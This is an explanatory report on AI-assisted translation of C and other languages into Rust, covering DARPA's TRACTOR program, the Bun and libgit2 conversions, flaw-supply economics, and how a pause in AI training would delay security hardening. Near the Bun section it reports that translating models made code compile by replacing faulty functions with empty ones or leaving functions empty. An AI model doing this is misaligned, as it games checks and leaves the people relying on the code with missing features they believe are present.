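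Dan Wallach manages DARPA's research program on automatic translation from C to Rust. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026), he estimates that roughly 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows exploit memory errors. Engineers have spent decades building protections around C rather than replacing it, including fuzzers, hardened memory systems and barriers that contain a hijacked program. Each of these helped, but none eliminated memory errors, according to *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026).

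### What Rust prevents

In C, programmers have to remember which parts of a program are still using each piece of memory. Suppose the pump controller discards a device's name when the device disconnects, and then records the name in its log:

```c
void forget_device(char *name)
{
    free(name);            /* gives the memory back */
    log_message(name);     /* reads it anyway */
}
```

A C compiler will build this, at most with a warning. But once the first line has run, another part of the program may store something else in that memory, such as a password, which then ends up in the log. An attacker who can choose what goes there can sometimes use this kind of mistake to take control of the machine.

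Here is the same function in Rust:

```rust
fn forget_device(name: String) {
    drop(name);            // gives the memory back
    log_message(&name);    // the compiler reports an error here
}
```

Every value in Rust has exactly one owner. Calling `drop` transfers ownership of the name, so `forget_device` can no longer use it, and the program won't compile until someone swaps the two lines. The `&` means that `log_message` only borrows the name. At any one time, either any number of functions may borrow a value to read it, or one may borrow it to change it. No function can use a borrowed value after its owner is gone.

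The length of a device's name isn't known when the code is compiled, so Rust prevents the overflow in `greet_device` with a check while the program runs. If a Rust version tried to copy 200 characters into sixteen bytes, it would stop with an error before overwriting anything. An attacker could still crash the controller this way but could not take it over.

The compiler can't check some operations, such as following a raw memory address or calling a function written in C. Programmers have to mark these with the keyword `unsafe`. Memory errors can survive in unsafe code, so a translation that is mostly unsafe code gains little security.

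### From C to Rust

The older way to translate code is by fixed rules. The tool C2Rust replaces each C operation with the closest Rust equivalent, which preserves the program's behavior well, including its flaws. In Wallach's example, C2Rust turns a three-line C program that greets the user by name into more than 30 lines of Rust. The translation handles raw memory addresses in unsafe code and still crashes if the user gives no name. A programmer's Rust version takes about six lines, contains no unsafe code and handles a missing name properly.

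A language model can write something closer to the programmer's version. Wallach gave Google's Gemini a C program that copies a password into eight bytes of memory, near the variable that records whether the password was right. A long input overwrites that variable and lets anyone in. Gemini's Rust version didn't have this flaw. It also exited quietly when the user gave no password, where the original would have crashed. That change is an improvement, but other code in a large program may depend on a detail that the model has silently changed.

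*Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (2024) reported that success rates in earlier work fell once the code exceeded about 100 lines. To handle longer programs, the paper's method split them into small pieces, translated each one separately, and checked that the translation gave the same outputs as the original.

Intel's tool IDEAS also works in small pieces, as Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, explain. Applied to the pump controller's library, it would work roughly like this:

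1. Ordinary software maps which functions and data structures depend on which others, and starts with those that depend on nothing else.
2. A language model receives one piece of C, the Rust versions of whatever that piece uses, and examples of how the rest of the library uses it. The model writes a Rust version.
3. The compiler checks the new code, with a setting that rejects anything unsafe. If it finds an error, the model tries again.
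4. The model writes a small unsafe wrapper, through which the remaining C code can call the new Rust code as if it were still C.
5. The tool builds the mixed library and runs the tests. If one fails, the model translates the piece again. Otherwise the tool moves on.

Once no C code needs the wrappers, the volunteer can delete them.

The tests in the last step are often the weak point. *RustAssure* (2025) warns that unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time, leave significant portions of large applications untested. AI can write some of the missing tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. On average, the tests exercised 88 percent of the branches in each library's code, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. They were as useful for guiding translations as tests written by experts. But none of the libraries had more than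 3,500 lines, and the method may not work as well on programs with millions of lines.

Another check is differential fuzzing, which feeds the same altered inputs to the old and new versions and looks for different results. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C library for reading GIF images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version kept the original's speed, but that people still had to supervise the translation. The company Runtime Verification used the same kind of check on parsing code from the Linux kernel. It copied the original's separate steps for counting and storing data because a known vulnerability lay in the gap between them. Without the counting step, the comparison could not have shown whether the rewrite removed that flaw.

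A constraint solver, which some tools use to check patches, can look for any input that makes the original code and its translation behave differently. *RustAssure* takes this approach, which is closer to a proof but much harder to apply to large programs.

A perfect copy of a faulty program would contain the fault, which complicates all of these comparisons. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory team that evaluates translators for DARPA generally expects a Rust version to behave exactly as the compiled C program does. But it excludes inputs known to trigger memory errors and similar faults from the automatic score and examines them separately. Okhravi and colleagues consider a silent change of behavior the worst outcome, and say the best way to translate such faults is still unclear.

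### DARPA's TRACTOR program

DARPA announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in July 2024 and started work in June 2025. The program aims to automate translation at the quality a skilled Rust programmer would produce, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*. Six teams are trying very different methods, some based mainly on machine learning and others on programming language theory. A team from Wisconsin, Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois received $5 million, according to Barrett-Wilt (2025) in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*. Intel also takes part.

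By September 2026, the Lincoln Laboratory had released two sets of small test programs and three larger projects, and it plans to add harder ones. It gives the teams some of the tests six months before an evaluation and keeps others hidden. Early in 2026, Wallach said it was too soon to call any team a winner. *ORBIT* (2026), which describes a competing translator, notes that the official report on an early set of 150 programs combines the teams' results, so outsiders can't see which programs each team failed on.

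Intel has published its own results on the second set, which contains 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each. A translation counted as a success only if it passed every test for that project:

| Model | Successes without test results | Successes when the model could use test results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

These are high success rates on projects chosen for difficult uses of memory. But Intel ran the tests itself, and some projects had only one test. Adding test results to the harness helped the weaker model more and halved the gap between the two models.

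The safety of a translation is harder to measure. Most of the 80 projects are libraries, which need some unsafe code so that existing C programs can still call them. Okhravi and colleagues count the operations that require `unsafe`, but this count can't show whether each one was necessary. In one case, a team's translator wrote a safe function and an unsafe wrapper for it, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function. An automatic count would not show that the safe code was useless.

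### Conversions finished in 2026

Arvinte and Cornelius also tried translating a much larger program, a command-line tool built on libgit2, which is a library for tracking changes to code. They left out its tests to see how much repair the translation would need. Using Claude Opus 4.6, IDEAS turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe code. The Rust version compiled, and its help command worked, but other commands crashed.

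Fixing it took a person eight hours and cost about $6.50 for a cheaper model. One fault was that the program compared two memory addresses instead of the values stored there. The model had also left several file functions empty. After the repairs, the program completed the project's official benchmark, and one complex command gave exactly the right output. Those checks don't cover the whole program, so other faults may remain.

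The Ladybird web browser project announced in February that it had used AI agents to translate about 25,000 lines of C++ to Rust in two weeks, according to ModelsLab's *How AI Migrated 25,000 Lines of C++ to Rust in 2 Weeks* (2026). A developer chose what to translate and in what order, and guided the agents with hundreds of short prompts. The project required both versions to produce identical output and reported no new faults.

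The largest of these conversions started from Zig, another language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of Zig and a long history of memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer, Bun's creator, translated it into Rust in 11 days in May with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. About 64 copies of the model worked at once. Two other copies reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

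Bun had an unusually good test suite, with more than a million checks, and the tests worked on both versions because they were written in TypeScript. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one Zig line checked a result and also updated a list. Rust strips checks of that type from released versions, so the equivalent Rust line disappeared and the list was never updated. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs.

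About 4 percent of Bun's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, partly because Bun still relies on C and C++ libraries. Some code outside those blocks was not safe either. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarizes a report, made public within days of the merge, that a function marked as safe could leave the program using memory it had already freed. The proposed fix was to mark the function unsafe, which warns other programmers of the danger without removing it.

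Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so his account may be favorable. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, also found the Rust version more stable under its own conditions, but said the unsafe code still needed auditing.

At one stage, the models working on Bun dealt with compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. The model translating the libgit2 tool also left file functions empty. A program that compiles may therefore be missing whole features, and somebody has to test it to find out.

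The cost of producing the code has nonetheless fallen enormously. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines by conventional means:

| Rewrite | Lines | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional rewriting (estimate) | 1 billion | $1 trillion | $1,000 |
| Bun | 535,496 | $165,000 | 31 cents |
| Command-line tool using libgit2 | 112,000 | About $2,500 | 2 cents |

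The AI figures cover only model fees for the translation, not people's time or later reviews, so the true difference is smaller than the table shows.

In December 2025, the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt wrote in a job advertisement that his goal was to "eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030" by combining AI and algorithms. The target was a million lines per engineer per month, according to ITPro's *‘1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code’*. After a backlash, a senior engineer said Microsoft had no plans to rewrite Windows with AI.

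Sumner's pace on Bun works out to nearly 1.5 million lines a month, faster than Hunt's target. But few organizations have tests like Bun's. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* argues that Microsoft probably has good automated tests too, but that the old systems that handle taxes, payments and social security would need substantial investment before automatic translation could work.

### What Android's figures imply

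Google has greatly reduced memory errors in Android by writing much of its new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, without translating most of its old code. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 percent by 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025). The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, so the share did not fall merely because other kinds of flaws became more common.

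*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had produced one potential memory vulnerability, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. One case is too few for a precise rate, and people have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code. But even if the Rust code contained another 50 undiscovered memory vulnerabilities, its rate would be about a hundredth of that for C and C++.

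About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is unsafe, similar to Bun's share. Developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent 25 percent less time reviewing Rust. The switch seems to have saved Google some work, though teams may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it.

Google concentrates on new code because old code tends to have far fewer vulnerabilities, according to Privacy Guides. People have already found and fixed many of the mistakes in old code, so a company with limited money gains more by writing its next feature in Rust than by rewriting something that has worked for 20 years.

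AI has weakened this argument. The very old flaws that Mythos Preview found suggest that some old code seemed safe partly because nobody could search it thoroughly. Attackers can now search it too. Rewriting has also become much cheaper, so it makes sense to rewrite more old code, starting with the most exposed parts.

Wallach thinks those parts are parsers, the code that turns incoming data into a form the rest of the program can use. By one estimate, which Wallach considers arguable, handwritten parsers cause 80 percent of recorded vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Chrome's developers have replaced the parsers for PNG images, web fonts and the data format JSON with Rust versions. In the pump controller's library, the volunteer could translate the few hundred lines that read messages from other devices and leave the rest in C.

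### Limits of a rewrite

Rust can't check whether a program does what it is supposed to do. If the C library lets any device stop a pump without checking its permission, a faithful Rust translation will too. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that Ubuntu's Rust versions of basic Linux commands drew 44 security advisories, none of them for memory errors. This is good evidence that Rust prevents memory errors, as its designers promised, and that many other flaws remain.

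In August, a post on Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, described an AI-assisted search of Rust code that confirmed 63 bugs. They included crashes like the one an overlong name would cause in the Rust version of `greet_device`. A crash can still do serious harm. Wallach notes that code that assumed a value would always be present led to an outage at Cloudflare in November 2025.

Many devices can't run an entirely safe version because their software has to control hardware directly. Arvinte and Cornelius also point out that some small processors have no Rust compiler. Newer hardware can offer another kind of protection. Recent Apple devices, for example, label pieces of memory and stop a program that crosses from one to another, but this doesn't protect computers already in use that lack this feature.

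In cars, aircraft and trains, safety standards can apply to the compiler as well as the software. Several companies already sell Rust compilers qualified for cars, but Wallach lists qualification for aircraft, rail and space only as future plans. Translating certified software would probably mean repeating much of its certification.

The maintainers also have to agree. Wallach says TRACTOR must convince a team to abandon its old code, which requires strong evidence that the new version does the same job. Old projects often lack the tests to provide that evidence. A volunteer who has spent 20 years on a C library may not know Rust, and accepting a translation would mean taking responsibility for thousands of unfamiliar lines. Even an enthusiastic organization may see this as a long project. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is funding a PhD at the University of Bristol on automatically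 translating Ubuntu's security tools (Daws, 2026, *Canonical backs Bristol PhD to automate C to Rust translation*).

### How much depends on stronger models

Existing models can translate programs of up to about 100,000 lines, at least with a good harness and someone to repair the result. Ladybird finished its conversion in February 2026, and Intel translated the libgit2 tool with a model from the same month. If a pause began now, programmers would still have considerably better models than either project used.

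The effect of a pause on Bun's conversion is less clear. Sumner used a model that Anthropic had not yet released and called the project "the bleeding edge of what's possible today". A pause early in 2026 might have delayed it. But nobody has published a test of an older model on the same task with the same harness, so the conversion may have depended more on the tests and repeated reviews than on the newer model. Anthropic has since released Fable 5, and a pause on training would not take it away.

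Stronger models would probably help most with large programs that have poor tests. A model that could accurately analyze a whole program might catch an empty function or a small change that would break something elsewhere. It could also replace more of the unsafe code that remains after a cautious translation. No public result yet shows AI translating a C program of several million lines into mostly safe Rust, so a pause might postpone that considerably.

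Checking the translated code costs more than translating it. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes securing 100 million lines of critical code and argues that human review has become the main bottleneck. At Bun's price, translating that much code would cost about $31 million in model fees. If a programmer could carefully review 200 lines an hour, reading it all once would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year. A more reliable model could reduce this work, and a pause would delay that. Better tests and tools for comparing the old and new versions could also reduce it, and engineers can build those with existing models.

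The obstacles are more ordinary for the pump controller's library. If it has 5,000 lines, translating it would cost between $100 and $1,500 at the prices above, and the volunteer could start this week. The volunteer would then need to learn enough Rust to maintain the result, and the pump company would need a compiler that works for its processor.

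## Does fixing flaws make attacks harder?

Patches and translations remove flaws, but programmers keep writing new code that contains new ones. Whether attackers eventually run short depends on the balance between the two:

*flaws next year = flaws now + flaws added by new code − flaws removed*

Suppose the pump controller's library contains 100 flaws, most of them unknown, and the volunteer removes 30 a year. If new code adds 10 a year, the library gets safer. If the volunteer starts accepting a lot of AI-written code, which adds 45 a year, it gets worse:

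| | Added per year | Removed per year | Left after one year | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little new code | 10 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| Much new code | 45 | 30 | 115 | 145 |

The volunteer publishes 30 fixes a year in both cases, so we can't tell the two cases apart by counting fixes. And the water company's controller gets safer only when somebody installs an update.

Reducing the number of flaws may not make attacks much harder, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw. If a library goes from 100 flaws to 40, the attacker may just have to search a little longer.

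### The argument from 2004 to 2017

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) questioned whether looking for flaws was worth the effort. When somebody publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw, and many users install the fix late. If the finder keeps quiet, attackers can use the flaw only if they find it themselves. They would then have a period of secret use, followed by the same public attacks once the flaw came out. So publishing reduces the expected damage only if

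*p × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage*

where *p* is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw on their own.

For example, suppose public attacks on slow updaters would cost $100 million, and secret use would cost another $20 million. Publishing helps only if *p* is above 100/120, or 83 percent. If users updated faster and public attacks cost only $10 million, *p* would have to be above 10/30, or 33 percent. Rescorla therefore recommended faster patching, which lowers the *p* needed for publishing to help.

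To estimate *p*, Rescorla asked whether people were using up the supply of flaws. If a program has few flaws left, somebody else will probably find the same one soon, but if the supply is practically endless, that will rarely happen. He looked at single versions of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, because all of a version's flaws are present at release. If people were using them up, discoveries should slow down over time.

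He found no statistically significant decline in any of the four. He also grouped about 1,400 flaws by when they first appeared, and of the four years he tested, only the flaws from 1999 showed a clear decline. On the most optimistic reading of his data, people took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws.

This is weak evidence that fixing flaws achieves nothing. Rescorla acknowledged that the samples were small and the database had many errors. He also couldn't measure how hard people were searching. If more people looked each year, they could have kept finding the same number of flaws even as fewer remained. He exempted research on automatic discovery, which he thought might well be worthwhile.

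Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested his conclusion with better data on one system, OpenBSD. They checked its source code by hand to find when each flaw was introduced. Of 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 had been there from the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that about 68 percent of the old flaws had been found, which would leave roughly 40.

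So fixing flaws can reduce the supply, at least in a project whose developers care more than most about security. But progress was slow, and finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure effort either, so some of the decline may have happened because people lost interest in looking for flaws. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD this year was in the code for nearly the whole period they studied. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, although newer programmers did not necessarily write safer code.

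OpenSSL's history shows why raw vulnerability counts can be misleading. After the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, the project got far more attention, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), a low count may simply mean that a project makes little effort to find its flaws.

RAND, an American think tank, studied more directly how often two parties find the same flaw, using a private collection of more than 200 zero-days. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure, according to Defense Daily. Outsiders found about 5.7 percent of a given collection within a year and 40 percent within 14 years, CyberScoop reports. With the invented damage figures above, a 40 percent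 chance that outsiders find a flaw would justify publishing it if users update quickly, but not if they update slowly.

The blogger hboeck accepts the figure for how long these flaws lasted but rejects RAND's 5.7 percent figure for overlap. To calculate the overlap, RAND would have needed to know about every zero-day that others were secretly holding. The 5.7 percent leaves out discoveries that stayed secret, so the true overlap is probably higher.

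The overlap also seems to be smaller in mature software. The researcher Katie Moussouris estimated that attackers and defenders had 9 percent of their finds in common in young software but only 0.8 percent in mature products, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*. The same article argues that better search tools reduce attackers' supply of vulnerabilities much faster than bug bounties do.

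All of these figures predate current AI systems, which may have raised the overlap. In 2004, one of Rescorla's critics wrote that finders often hit the same bugs, and Rescorla (2004) replied on the mailing list that this was "certainly an open question". In 2026, Calif and Wiz independently found the same PHP flaw within a few months of each other. If many people use similar models, a flaw that a defender finds is more likely to be one an attacker would also find, which makes it more worth fixing.

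### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when both sides search harder. In their simple model, a system has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find and fix *D*, each at random. The expected number that attackers can use is

*A × (N − D) / N*

The fraction is the share of flaws that defenders missed. If the pump controller has ten flaws and both sides search equally hard, the results are:

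| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more flaws to use. Past the halfway point, defenders have already fixed most of the flaws that attackers find. Rescorla's pessimism fits the top rows of the table, where a fix is unlikely to remove a flaw that an attacker also has.

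Garfinkel and Dafoe think the short-term effect of automated tools is ambiguous, because the tools help both sides find more flaws but may also lead them to the same ones. If attackers and defenders each found the same five flaws in the controller, attackers would have no flaws left to use, rather than 2.5. In the long run, defenders would clearly benefit if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than new code added more. The basic model does not include new code.

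It also treats a flaw as gone once a defender has found it, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that attackers can use a flaw until the defender has both found and fixed it. Suppose each side finds eight of the ten flaws, but the water company installs only four of the eight fixes. Attackers can learn about the other four flaws by studying the patches, and they can expect to have found 1.6 of the two flaws that defenders missed. That gives them 5.6 usable flaws, more than at any point in the table.

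In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin expects much the same across the whole software industry, with a difficult transition for anyone who doesn't install patches immediately.

### Is the supply of flaws running out?

Nobody knows how many flaws Linux or Java contains, so nobody can say how close defenders are to fixing them all. One clue would be how often separate searches find the same flaws, since more overlap suggests that fewer are left. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws and a second finds 50, including 20 that the first had found. The first search found two-fifths of the second's flaws, so it probably found about two-fifths of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 100.

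Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger jumped to more than 1,600 by November, which could mean that its models are running out of new flaws to find in these projects. But many of the duplicates may be older than they look, because the ledger is updated so infrequently. Similar models with similar instructions also tend to find the same flaws and miss the same others, which makes the remaining supply of flaws look smaller than it is. Duplicates are also only 4.4 percent of all the findings.

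Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, borrows a comparison with fishing in a murky lake, where no longer catching anything may mean that the lake is empty or that you need a net instead of a pole. Language models, for example, found old flaws in some programs that fuzzers had already tested for years. A better model or harness could likewise find flaws in a program that today's models have searched thoroughly.

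In November, Linus Torvalds wrote that, according to another developer, fixes were now arriving faster than new reports in BPF, one part of Linux. He thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that "we *may* be starting to see the tide starting to turn" (Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026)). Some people read his remark less cautiously, as a sign that the worst was over.

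If the developer is right, the backlog of known flaws in BPF is shrinking. The number of unknown flaws may be falling too, but reports would also slow down if people had moved on to other code. Elsewhere, reports had increased rapidly for months. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and a record 974 in September.

The people who check the patches are also getting tired. Lorenzo Stoakes, a Linux developer, said in November that he would stop reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains, because about half the changes he sees in review were now AI-generated. If other reviewers do the same, fewer fixes will get into Linux, even if there are just as many flaws to fix.

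It is also hard to tell how much of the growth in Linux comes from AI. In August, Torvalds called unusually large test versions a "new normal" and attributed the number of fixes to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. He blamed AI for another large version in September, but he was mostly joking. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, points out that nobody had checked, although Linux has a tag for its changes that could be used to do so.

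Programmers are adding code faster than ever. Linux 7.4 took in a record 19,671 changes before its first test version, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Some of these are fixes, and others add features. If one change in a thousand introduced a vulnerability, the new version would gain about 20, which AI reviewers would easily keep up with. If one in a hundred did, it would gain nearly 200, which might cancel out much of the reviewers' work.

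There seems to be no good measurement of the true rate at which AI-written code adds flaws. AI introduces vulnerabilities in over 10 percent of the code it generates, according to the CSIS report, but reviewers and AI tools catch some of them before release. A rise in flaws found in new code could also be due to people now searching that code much more carefully. The equation's term for added flaws is therefore mostly a guess, and nobody can yet say whether the total is rising or falling.

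### How few flaws attackers use

Attackers use about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed, according to Clubic's November article on the public catalogue. But the catalogue gained more than twice as many flaws this year as last year. If the share stayed the same, the number of new flaws used in attacks also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

The share is even lower for flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 CVEs credited to the company, or 0.45 percent. At the general rate, attackers would have used about six. The difference could be chance, since the numbers are small.

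VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity sees the two cases as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Attackers may never have wanted to use most of these flaws, because the flaws were hard to exploit or were in software that few valuable targets run, in which case fixing them achieved little.

But a successful repair program would produce the same numbers. If maintainers fix a flaw before attackers know about it, and users install the fix in time, nobody attacks through it. Effective defense therefore makes the flaws it fixes seem less important. The figures also leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers may not have used the newest flaws yet.

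To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare similar organizations that did and did not install the same fixes. If attackers left both groups alone, the fixes probably mattered little. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. When Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw just before the Pwn2Own contest, most of the teams planning to attack Firefox withdrew, so that fix seems to have come just in time. The Register, quoted by Slashdot, reports that attackers increasingly target flaws that AI has found. But Hendrix and Faler note that the security company Dataminr questioned in October whether the widely feared wave of break-ins is arriving.

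### Flaws that stronger AI would leave

Saxe hopes that AI agents will give defenders the advantage, but in his October post he argues that even superintelligent AI could not fix every flaw. He divides flaws into easy and hard ones. An easy flaw, such as a memory error, is wrong no matter what the program is for. He thinks cheap superintelligence could find and fix most of these with little human help.

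To recognize a hard flaw, somebody has to know what people want the program to do. In Saxe's example, only doctors with US citizenship may see certain patient records, but the program also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens. If nobody wrote the rule down, even a perfect reader of the code couldn't tell that this is a mistake. Sometimes nobody has decided what the rule is. The pump controller might let every technician stop every pump, and only the water company can say whether it should.

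Mathematical proofs don't remove this difficulty. A proof might show that a program can safely run any file that meets certain conditions. If attackers take over the trusted website that supplies the files, the proof is still correct, but the files may no longer meet those conditions.

Saxe's other reason is that modern systems span many organizations that don't show each other their code. Suppose the pump company also runs an online service that passes commands to its controllers. The service's programmers and the controller's programmers each assume that the other program checks who sent each command. Each program may look fine on its own, and an AI system that can read only one of them couldn't confirm what the other does.

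And attackers don't always need a flaw, so even perfect code would not stop every attack. Saxe imagines a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which talks people into giving it their passwords and credit card details. It then uses these to rent more computers and make more copies of itself.

Fixing flaws is still worthwhile, and Saxe wants defenders to fix as many as they can, especially in widely used code. Even if defenders can never find every flaw, they could make it quite expensive for attackers to find a usable one first. How much that would help depends on how many of the flaws attackers use are easy in Saxe's sense. If Wallach's estimate of 70 percent for memory errors also holds for those flaws, most of them are easy.

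## How much hardening a pause would postpone

Existing models would keep working through a pause, so a pause postpones only the hardening that needs a stronger model. To estimate how much that is, we can split the work into kinds. For each kind, let *w* be its share of the work that defenders would otherwise get done, and let *s* be the fraction of it that the models existing when the pause begins could not do. A pause of *P* months then leaves

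*shortfall = P × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃)*

The shortfall is measured in months of work at the pre-pause rate. If defenders were making 100 repairs a month before the pause, a three-month shortfall would mean 300 fewer repairs.

### An illustrative estimate

Nobody has measured *w* or *s*. The numbers below are only an illustration, though test results make some values more plausible than others:

| Kind of work | *w* | *s* | *w × s* |
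|---|---|---|---|
| Simple flaws | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.060 |
| Hard flaws and reliable fixes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Rewriting in memory-safe languages | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.290 |

With these numbers, a 12-month pause leaves a shortfall of 12 × 0.29, or about 3.5 months of work. Simple flaws make up three-fifths of the work but only a fifth of the shortfall, because cheap existing models can find mistakes like the missing length check in the pump controller's library.

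The 0.5 for hard flaws may be too high. Suppose again that today's best agents get 60 of 100 hard patches right and that a year of progress would raise this to between 70 and 77. Then only 14 to 22 percent of the newer model's correct patches would need that model. With an *s* of 0.2, the shortfall drops to 2.6 months. But those tests start with a known flaw, and a newer model might also find hard flaws that older ones miss, so 0.2 could be too low.

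Rewriting is assigned 0.7 because there is no public case of AI turning several million lines of C into mostly safe Rust. For a library of 5,000 lines, like the volunteer's, *s* is probably close to zero.

The result depends heavily on *s*:

| Assumption | Shortfall after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| Every *s* is 0.05 | 0.6 months |
| The values in the example | 3.5 months |
| Every *s* is 0.9 | 10.8 months |

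Much of the disagreement about a pause is disagreement about this number. David Bianco of Cisco, who thinks the newest models bring defenders only small improvements, would presumably choose something near 0.05, while someone who expects the next models to transform defense would choose a much higher value.

The formula treats *s* as constant, which overstates the loss early on. On the first day of a pause, defenders lose nothing, because the models they would be missing don't exist yet. If each *s* rose steadily from zero to its example value over the year, the average would be half as large and the shortfall would be 1.7 months.

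It can also understate the loss, because it assumes that defenders would have kept working at the old rate. Suppose stronger models would have let them do 18 months' worth of work during a 12-month pause. Even if existing models let them maintain the old rate, they would end the pause six months' worth of work behind. But the faster rate would require maintainers to review 50% more fixes than they do now, and most already have more reports than they can handle.

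A company that has to postpone rewriting a large program because of a pause would probably fix more simple flaws in the meantime. It might make as many repairs as before, but it would miss some of the most valuable ones.

### Catching up afterward

In the example, 71 percent of the work isn't delayed at all. The rest has to wait for the pause to end and then for defenders to work through the backlog, so a shortfall of 3.5 months doesn't mean that every repair arrives 3.5 months late.

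Suppose defenders were making 100 repairs a month, so that the pause leaves 348 undone. When it ends, they immediately get the models they were missing and work 25 percent faster than before. The extra 25 repairs a month clear the backlog in about 14 months. If defenders make the postponed repairs in the order they were due, each is about 13 months late. Attackers would have an extra year to find those flaws, which are mostly the hard ones.

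Defenders might not get the missing models as soon as a pause ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting the computing power used for training leads to rapid progress afterward only if the restriction ends suddenly and progress can largely return to where it would have been. Companies could quickly start the large training runs they had put off, but they couldn't quickly make up for a year of missed experiments. If models stayed a year behind, some of the postponed hardening would too.

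A sudden recovery in AI progress after a pause could also help attackers, which is the kind of overhang Joe Carlsmith warns about. Companies could reduce this danger by giving the new models to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### A check against Anthropic's queue

Anthropic's open-source findings suggest that defenders would not use a new model's discoveries as promptly as the formula assumes. According to VulnCheck's counts from the company's ledger, 30,617 findings were not yet public on November 2. Anthropic had made 4,613 public in the preceding 55 days, about 84 a day. At that rate, clearing the queue would take 365 days even if no new findings were added.

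If every AI model had stopped finding flaws on November 2, Anthropic would still have had about a year's worth of findings to publish. The models added 11,813 findings in the same 55 days, about 215 a day, so the queue is growing. A pause would not stop those models from searching.

If enough simple flaws are already waiting to be repaired, a year without new ways to find them would delay no repairs. In that case, *s* is zero for simple flaws, and the shortfall in the example falls from 3.5 months to 2.8.

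The figure of 365 days is rough, partly because a finding can become public without anyone having fixed it. Anthropic also updates the ledger in large batches, so the rate over 55 days may depend mostly on when it uploaded them. If most of the duplicates and withdrawn findings that the ledger gained in that time were among the 4,613, Anthropic published fewer than 3,000 distinct findings that it still stood by. The queue probably contains many duplicates and mistakes too, which would make it shorter than it looks.

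The queue is much longer when measured in repairs. Even if most of the findings in it turned out to be worthless, maintainers would need years to fix the rest at their recent pace.

A better model could still be useful when there is a long queue of findings. It might find a flaw more dangerous than any in the queue, or confirm the waiting findings more reliably and so shorten the queue. The length of the queue also isn't evidence about how much a better model would help with rewriting old code.

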